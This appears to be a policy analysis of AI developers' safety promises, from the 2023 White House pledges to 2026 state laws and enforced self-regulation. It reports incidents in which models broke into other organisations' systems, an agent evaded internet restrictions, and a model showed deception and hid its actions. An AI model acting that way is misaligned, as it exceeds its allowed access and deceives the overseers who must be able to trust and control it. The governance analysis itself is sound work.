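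The scores can also be too generous. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but that includes full scores for companies that produce neither. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had a commercial incentive to do anyway. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The study also doesn't measure what the companies would have done without the pledges.

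Compliance is hard to judge, largely because the commitments are vaguely worded. The companies agreed, for example, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is unclear what would break that promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies report after about six months on what they changed. Their results are good evidence that most companies did not demonstrate compliance, but much weaker evidence that they broke their commitments.

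### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more precise promises. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

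Several companies missed the deadline, which is easy to check. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment, found that 12 companies had produced frameworks. That left about eight signatories without one ten months after the deadline. This was a plain breach, though some of them could argue that they build no frontier models. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six months to publish it.

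The promise to stop is much harder to test, because each company chooses its own threshold. The December assessment scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices in the 12 frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent. The companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or name the capabilities that would make them pause development, and without such a threshold nobody can tell whether a company has broken its promise to stop.

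This assessment scores what companies wrote, so a careful company with a poor document may score badly. The study of the White House pledges has the opposite limitation. The assessment's scores are also going out of date, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August.

A dispute over Google shows that even a fairly specific promise can leave room for argument. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers had examined the model. Google had labelled the March version experimental, and the commitments did not specify whether an experimental release needs a same-day report.

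### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Some promises required an obvious sacrifice. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort over four years. Computing power was scarce, and the chips the team used would not be available to train or run products.

The words "to date" made the pledge smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computation by July 2023, so the team was owed 20. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 over four years, and the pledge would take 1.3 per cent of that.

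Even so, OpenAI seems not to have delivered. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving its share. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left at the same time, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

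OpenAI then described the promise differently. In a July 2024 letter to US senators, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had always meant the 20 per cent to cover safety work across the whole company. Altman repeated this in public. But the 2023 announcement had tied the computing power to the new team and to one research problem. The later version also omits the words "to date", so it could require much more computing power than the original, but OpenAI could use that power for almost anything it chooses to call safety.

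Under that reading, some of the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 might count. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring uses an estimated 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. The matching figure is a coincidence, since it is a share of a different total, and monitoring a model is not research into making one safe.

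This probably violated the spirit of the original promise, though not yet its literal terms, because the four years run until July 2027. Only OpenAI's records of who used its chips could settle this, and the pledge did not require the company to publish them. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms, though Leike made his complaint under his own name.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

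OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI said it would release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would stop developing any model whose risk remained "critical". The second version, published in April 2025, added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

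To use the exception, OpenAI must confirm that the danger in the world has changed and publicly announce that it is making an adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less if a rival's model already poses the same danger. For example, if anyone can use that model to plan a biological attack, blocking the same answers in ChatGPT protects few people. This is true if the two models are close substitutes, but an additional unguarded model can still add risk if it is more capable, easier to use or available to many more people.

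A more serious problem arises if several developers have the same clause. Suppose three companies provide safety of 0.8 and a fourth releases a dangerous model at 0.3. Each of the three may then drop to just above 0.3 and still be "more protective" than the fourth. Only the condition about overall risk prevents this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. The example is plausible because Anthropic's policy had a similar exception from October 2024.

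The clause makes OpenAI's promise easier to interpret. OpenAI disclosed in advance that its safeguards depended partly on its competitors, so a regulator could give them less weight. The clause also requires OpenAI to announce any use of it, which would warn the regulator, and using it without an announcement would be a breach.

Critics found other changes in the 2025 version harder to defend. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that it dropped a general promise to test versions of a model specially trained to reveal dangerous abilities, and that OpenAI did not list this among its changes. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* adds that the document allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous systems. OpenAI was entitled to make all of these revisions.

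### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most demanding promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards. If the safeguards fell behind the models, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic might have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused for several months.

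Anthropic has disclosed some small breaches of its safety policy. In October 2024, for example, it reported finishing one set of evaluations three days late. It made bigger changes by revising the policy. In the first version, Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level before training any model that reached the third, but it later dropped that promise. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied third-level safeguards to a model, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, criticised the change.

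Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish roadmaps of its safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

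Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for the company to stop on its own while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. The race models partly support this, since a leader that slows down too much loses to a runner-up with lower standards.

But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A developer with a large lead gives up little by pausing, so it needs no promise to make it pause. The pledge was valuable mainly when a rival was close behind, and the new version excludes that case. Chris Painter of METR told TIME he had a different concern, that without fixed thresholds danger could grow gradually and never reach a point that set off an alarm.

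Anthropic did not break its own rules by changing the policy, which had always allowed amendments. For a regulator, however, the pledge failed the durability test because it lasted 29 months. Anthropic never announced a pause under it, so nobody can know whether the company would have kept the pledge under pressure. Anthropic did revise the policy publicly and explain why, which is better than breaching it in secret. The new risk reports may also help outsiders notice problems.

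### The pauses of 2026

Both companies began to hold back six months after the pledge disappeared, and after incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing.

| When | What the company stopped | What came before | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | OpenAI: running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack on Hugging Face | Resumed case by case, with tighter controls |
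| 7 August | OpenAI: slowed development of Astra, its next model | Tests of Astra's hacking ability | Smaller-scale work continued |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Both of the above | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models | Temporary |
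| Late September | OpenAI: training and other work involving tools for its most capable models | An agent that evaded internet restrictions | To resume once OpenAI trusted its new safeguards |
| Late September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests showing deception | Shelved |

The Anthropic entry comes from the company's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the first entry for late September comes from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

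OpenAI's tighter controls took substantial engineering work and, according to Help Net Security, caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Staff had 30 minutes to show that a serious monitoring alert was a false alarm, and otherwise were expected to pause the activity. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported that the company was moving resources to safety.

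OpenAI probably made the largest sacrifice with GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was nearly finished. Accounts differ on how final the decision was. Sanger writes that OpenAI ended work on the model after it showed high levels of deception and covered up its actions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported only that the company had shelved a public release planned for October. Sanger quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on the decision: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

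### Did earlier promises cause the restraint?

OpenAI's slowdown of its Astra model is the best evidence that a prior commitment influenced a developer. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stated that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

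It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything the framework required. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a model at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead slowed development and, by its later account, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. That may have complied if those controls were adequate, or if the requirement applied only when OpenAI found a critical capability, not when it was merely unable to rule one out. OpenAI wrote the framework and also decided these questions.

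The framework cannot be the reason for all of the measures. OpenAI restricted research clusters because of the Hugging Face incident, before it reached its conclusion about GPT-6.1 Astra. Its monitoring rules for training and evaluation covered every model at least as capable as the earlier Sol, not just Astra. The April 2025 framework's main thresholds concerned biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so a finding of deception did not clearly oblige OpenAI to shelve Astra. OpenAI may also have shelved it because customers would have had little use for an agent that hid what it was doing.

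OpenAI's statement of 18 August attributes the measures to the incident, the evidence about Astra and fast progress in its research. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. But Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, as saying that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again". Both statements can be true, since one incident may have shown OpenAI how inadequate its general standards were.

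Anthropic's conduct is stronger evidence that incidents mattered. After dropping its pledge to pause, it suspended evaluations and some training in August and delayed its next model in November. It had announced no such pause while the pledge was in force. The comparison is imperfect because its models had become more capable in the meantime, and a developer may pause when the danger is real, regardless of what it has promised.

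Fear of regulation could also have contributed. An article on Democratic Rep. Ted Lieu's website discusses a proposed AI Kill Switch Act alongside the tighter controls on Astra. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Outlook India, 73 per cent of respondents worried that the companies had done too little to guard against serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House its plans for Astra. But the administration opposed new rules, so the threat of federal regulation was weak that summer. The companies still risked lawsuits and investigations under existing law.

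Incidents therefore seem the most likely cause of most of the restraint, with the framework shaping how OpenAI treated Astra. Nobody outside the companies can confirm this. OpenAI did not publish its original training schedule, so outsiders cannot tell how much the two weeks delayed training. Some work might have stopped anyway while engineers moved it to more secure systems. OpenAI also set the conditions for restarting its largest run and decided when it had met them.

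This uncertainty limits how much a regulator should raise its estimate of *k*. A pause is much better evidence about a developer's promises if it comes before anything has gone wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the regulator thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic. After a public scandal, a sincere developer would pause with probability 0.9, and an opportunistic one would pause with probability 0.6 to protect its reputation. Seeing a pause then raises the probability that the developer is sincere from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. If there were no scandal, and the probability of a pause were still 0.9 for a sincere developer but 0.1 for an opportunistic one, seeing a pause would raise it to 90 per cent.

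The August events also led to another revision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold. The revision could strengthen the rules using what the company had just learned, or it could relax a threshold that had become inconvenient.

### The White House accord of September 2026

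On 29 September six companies signed the one-page Joint Commitment. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its wording, which sets out four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
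- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they reveal.

The accord requires companies to find and fix problems, but none of its four layers sets a level of danger at which training or release must wait. In Seoul, the signatories had at least promised that, in the extreme case, they would not build a model whose risks they could not control.

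The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", which Outlook India explains as political and reputational pressure. According to Mondaq, no agency supervises compliance, and the text does not specify auditors' qualifications, testing methods, a standard of independence, or what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. PYMNTS notes that companies need not publish their audit results. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the 2023 pledges.

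The vague audit requirement drew particular criticism. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and sees a giant loophole in the deal. Her company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but Mondaq makes a similar point about evaluators chosen and paid by the company they evaluate.

Fewer leading companies signed the "super intelligence" accord than made the 2023 pledges. Microsoft and Amazon had joined the first round of pledges and scored above average for disclosure. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. xAI signed the accord, although it had not made the 2023 pledges.

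The accord leaves room for a law, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". The government has also set up an interagency Super Intelligence Force to study the subject. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force was announced on 4 October and was to report within 120 days. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The task force had already taken its first action by then, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026).

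The clearest step signatories have taken since then is admitting outside evaluators. Anthropic did so first, and OpenAI followed with more restrictions. Both companies had pledged to do this before the accord, so the accord may have made no difference.

On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed on dates. By 31 December they are to hire an auditor, form an internal team, and announce how they will introduce controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they should not enter. CNA reports that they also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their commitment on the board committee is weaker, saying only that they "will aim" to have it meet by that date.

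The dates make parts of the accord testable for the first time. Anyone can call it a breach if a signatory has no auditor on 1 January. But a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor, giving it little access and keeping its report private, and outsiders would then have no way of knowing whether the company's controls work.

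## Can the law enforce a developer's own commitments?

No agency can fine a company merely for ignoring the White House accord. A legislature can change that by letting each developer write its own safety rules and then punishing any developer that breaks them.

John Braithwaite proposed this arrangement, *enforced self-regulation*, in 1982, and he and Ian Ayres developed it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their version, a company drafts rules that suit its own operations and submits them to an agency, which approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The company's own inspectors check compliance and must tell the agency if managers overrule them. The state can prosecute the company for breaking an approved rule.

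The company knows its operations better than officials do and can revise a rule faster than a legislature can. But it can also write rules that are easy to satisfy, so the agency has to approve them. The American state laws on AI follow much of this scheme but leave out the approval.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Its main duties fall on developers of these models whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

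Each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of models used only inside the company. But the law sets no capability threshold and requires no particular safeguard, so a developer can comply with the law while committing to little.

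A developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The same penalty applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Amendments to the bill reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

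In the earlier example, a developer saved $50 million by skipping a safety test. A single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. Prosecutors might count several violations, but they would need 50 to match the gain. The law probably deters developers more through publicity than through fines, since customers could lose trust in a developer after an official finding of a breach.

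The law also makes breaches easier to detect. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that they can sue an employer that retaliates. The attorney general's office is also building its own AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

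The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. So a developer might not have to report an agent that escapes from a test environment and hurts nobody.

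### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

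New York's RAISE Act requires no audit, but it creates a permanent office to oversee developers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office is in the Department of Financial Services and can make rules. Developers will send it their safety reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They must also file disclosure statements, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists a penalty of $1,000 for each day a statement is missing or a false one goes uncorrected.

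Accounts of the act's main penalty differ. The first version allowed fines of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Mondaq reported that the governor planned to cut these to $1 million and $3 million, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the final cap as $1 million per violation.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the law's framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The law also sets standards for the auditor's competence and independence. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days, and fines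 reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The audit raises the chance of detecting a breach, but it doesn't fix a weak framework, because a developer can still pass if it does only the little it promised.

California has taken the opposite approach and will regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer may pay such an organization at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. If someone sues the developer over harm its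 model caused, an audit that followed the agency's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. An earlier draft, which Thomas describes, would have given approved developers some protection from liability.

The second law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing, and the agency can remove them from the register for violations.

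The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before California must publish its criteria and two years before its register must open. The first audits may therefore set the customary standard before any state has decided what a good audit is.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union imposes binding duties on developers and uses a voluntary document to explain how to meet them. Its AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

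The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way the law can enforce a developer's own commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but has to show by other means that it meets them.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission fines companies for breaching the act, not the Code, but a signatory that ignores the Code loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the act. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

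Each signatory to the Code agrees to write its own safety framework, and the Code prescribes more of the content than California does. Every framework must deal with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A signatory also agrees to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so European officials have to judge whether those criteria satisfy the act.

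### A broken promise as deception

American law can also apply to promises that no safety statute covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, which it interprets as those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has long used this ban against companies that broke their published privacy policies. The FTC could bring a similar case against an AI developer that promised in its advertising to have outsiders test every model before release, then released one without that testing. The Cato Institute suggests that the FTC could enforce the White House accord this way.

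A deception case over a broken safety promise would face several obstacles. The promise has to be specific enough to be false, and a promise of "robust" controls may be too vague. The Cato Institute asks who would decide what counts as robust, and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from a lawsuit. The promise also has to matter to customers, but developers may address their safety pledges mainly to governments. Finally, a developer that meant its promise when it made it and later announces a change probably hasn't deceived anyone.

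The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It typically obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 over breaches of a 2012 privacy order. An AI developer could therefore break one promise at little expense, although breaching a resulting order might be very expensive.

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, though the investigation may end without charges. The agency's chair distrusts the companies' safety campaign, so it is hard to predict how strictly he would enforce their safety promises.

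States have their own laws against deception. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company broke its own internal policies and admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

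OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when the IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

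The state brought two claims, under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint's first page does not name SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only a fine for breaking a framework, while the older laws let a court order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits.

The nuisance claim is based on the allegation that unsafe testing endangered the public, not on anything OpenAI promised. If it succeeds, a developer that had made no promises could lose a similar case.

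### The incentive to promise less

A developer can avoid a penalty for breaking its word by keeping its promises or by promising less. An invented example shows when it will promise less. The developer first writes a framework that promises a safety level of either 0.8 or 0.4. The stronger promise brings it goodwill worth 2, and the weaker one brings 1. It then learns whether a rival is close behind, which has a 50% chance, and decides whether to keep its promise. Providing 0.8 instead of 0.4 lowers its payoff by 0.3 if no rival is close and by 5 if one is. Breaking the promise lowers its payoff by 0.5 because it loses trust.

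Without a law, the developer promises a safety level of 0.8. It keeps the promise if no rival is close, since 0.3 is less than 0.5. If a rival is close, it lowers safety to 0.4. It gains 1.6 on average, compared with 1 from the weaker promise, and average safety is 0.6.

Now suppose a law adds an expected fine of 5 for a breach. A developer that promised a safety level of 0.8 would keep its word even with a rival close behind, but it would lose 0.65 on average. It therefore promises 0.4 instead and gains 1. The developer always obeys its framework, but average safety falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

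This assumes that the developer can't amend its framework between the two moves. If it can, it promises 0.8 and rewrites the promise when a rival gets close. It loses 0.5 in trust but pays no fine.

| Legal arrangement | Promise | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Large fine, free amendment | 0.8 at first | 0.6 |
| Large fine, no amendment | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Large fine, no amendment, legal minimum of 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

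A small fine also leaves average safety at 0.6. With an expected fine of 0.5, the developer would still promise 0.8 and break the promise when a rival was close.

SB 53 imposes small fines and lets developers amend their frameworks easily. A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. In principle, it could weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. The law therefore gives developers little reason to promise less, but it also does little to make them keep their promises. Its main benefit in this example is that the developer has to disclose the change instead of secretly breaching its framework.

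### What the frameworks have said since

The documents developers have published since SB 53 passed partly fit this account. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Other developers could do the same and put their boldest promises in a document the state does not enforce. SB 53 would still apply to that document in one respect, because the law bans false statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

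Two months later, Anthropic revised its voluntary policy and removed its pledge to pause. The removal is weak evidence that SB 53 made the company promise less, because the law probably did not require it to keep that pledge and the company blamed competition.

In OpenAI's first dispute under the law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company in February 2026 of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

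OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safety report released with the model had clarified the requirement, limiting it to models that also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI may well have meant this from the start. But a developer that can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of release can avoid a fine without visibly weakening its commitment.

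Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He summarised the requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". SB 53 still requires more than deception law, since a developer can avoid a deception claim by publishing no plan. Several companies that signed the Seoul commitments never produced a framework, which SB 53 makes illegal for the companies it covers.

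None of this proves that the law changed what developers promise, since their frameworks were vague before it took effect. OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra also suggests that its framework still had some substance once it became legally enforceable, though the company had other reasons to be careful. A better test would compare the frameworks' wording before and after January 2026, and check whether companies below the revenue threshold changed theirs less.

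### Minimum content, amendment and approval

A legal minimum directly prevents developers from promising less. In the example, a minimum of 0.8 with a large fine raises safety to 0.8 in every case. But the developer then loses 0.65 on average, so it has reason to fight the law. The legislature also has to know what level to require, and by setting that level it makes the main decision that enforced self-regulation was supposed to leave to the company.

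A milder rule would require each developer to state in its framework a test result that would make it stop and the evidence that would let it resume. Developers could still choose weak conditions, but customers and governments could compare them, so a vague promise would no longer earn as much goodwill as a strong one.

Limiting how developers can amend their frameworks is risky unless the law also sets a minimum for what they must promise. If California required a year's notice before a developer could weaken its framework, and raised the fine enough to matter, the developer in the example would write 0.4 at the start. A narrower limit that might do less harm would hold each model to the framework in force when its training began, but let the developer change the terms for its next model. The developer would still have some reason to promise less, but each promise would bind it for a shorter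 time.

Braithwaite's original scheme addresses this problem through outside approval. An agency could reject a promise of 0.4 from a developer that can afford 0.8 and accept it from one that can't. It would need staff who understand the costs, which developers have reason to exaggerate, and it would have to act quickly enough not to delay safety improvements.

California has negotiated with a developer in this way once, when OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025. The attorney general's office investigated the plan for a year and a half, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) records that OpenAI made concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". The state had bargaining power because OpenAI wanted to complete the restructuring. An agency that had to approve every framework would always have similar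 power. Neither SB 53 nor SB 813 creates such an agency, although New York's new office might come closer if its rules can specify what a framework must contain.

Governments could also reward strong promises, for example by having public agencies buy only from companies with strict frameworks. If this raised what the developer earns by promising 0.8 from 2 to 4, the developer would make that promise and keep it, even under a large fine with no right to amend. It would gain 1.35 on average, compared with 1 from the weaker promise.

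### An industry body under supervision

The law can have an industry write one set of rules for all its companies, instead of letting each company write its own. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes such rules for American brokerage firms. It is a private body that more than 3,000 firms must join, and it can fine, suspend or permanently bar its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it and must approve its major rules. Minor changes take effect at once, but Thomas notes that the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

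Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty modelled a self-regulating industry body in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005). In the model, customers entrust money to agents who can lie about the returns. The agents are members of the industry body, which decides how often to investigate them and acts in their interests. If investigations are rare, customers have to let agents keep a larger share of the returns to give them a reason to report honestly. Lax enforcement therefore raises the agents' profits even though they compete with each other, so the body investigates less than customers would like.

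When the government can investigate too, the industry body increases its own investigations by just enough to keep the government from stepping in.

A simplified example with invented numbers applies this to AI. Suppose that inspecting a share *q* of model releases is worth 10*q* − 5*q*² to the public, and that developers would choose a share of 0.2 on their own. If government inspections cost 4 per unit, the government will add inspections until the total share reaches 0.6, where the benefit of one more equals its cost. Developers find government inspectors more disruptive than the industry's, so the industry body inspects 0.6 itself and the government never has to step in. If the industry's inspections cost only 2 per unit, the ideal share would be 0.8, but the body has no reason to exceed 0.6. If the government lacked experts and had to spend 8 per unit, it would stop at 0.2, which developers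 would choose anyway, so the threat of government inspection would achieve nothing. The government therefore still has to pay for the ability to inspect releases itself, even when the industry body does all the inspections.

Thomas proposes a body like FINRA for AI. Congress would create an agency to supervise the body and require every developer above certain thresholds, such as for computing power or revenue, to join it. The Frontier Model Forum, which every major American developer except xAI had joined when Thomas wrote, would become this body. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to pass further tests before releasing it. The body could suspend a model released without completing those tests, and the agency could sue if the body failed to act.

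A common rulebook would weaken the incentive to promise less. In the two-move example, safety of 0.8 reduced the developer's payoff so much because a rival might overtake it. If the rival had to follow the same rule, the extra safety might reduce the payoff by 0.3, whether or not the rival was close. The developer would then gain 1.7 from promising 0.8 and keeping its word, so it would support a strict rule. Thomas argues that a statute would also protect such cooperation from competition law, as it does in finance.

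A shared body works only for safety measures that developers would want if their rivals adopted them too. Where the benefits go mainly to outsiders, its members may all prefer a weak rule, and the body would help them agree on one.

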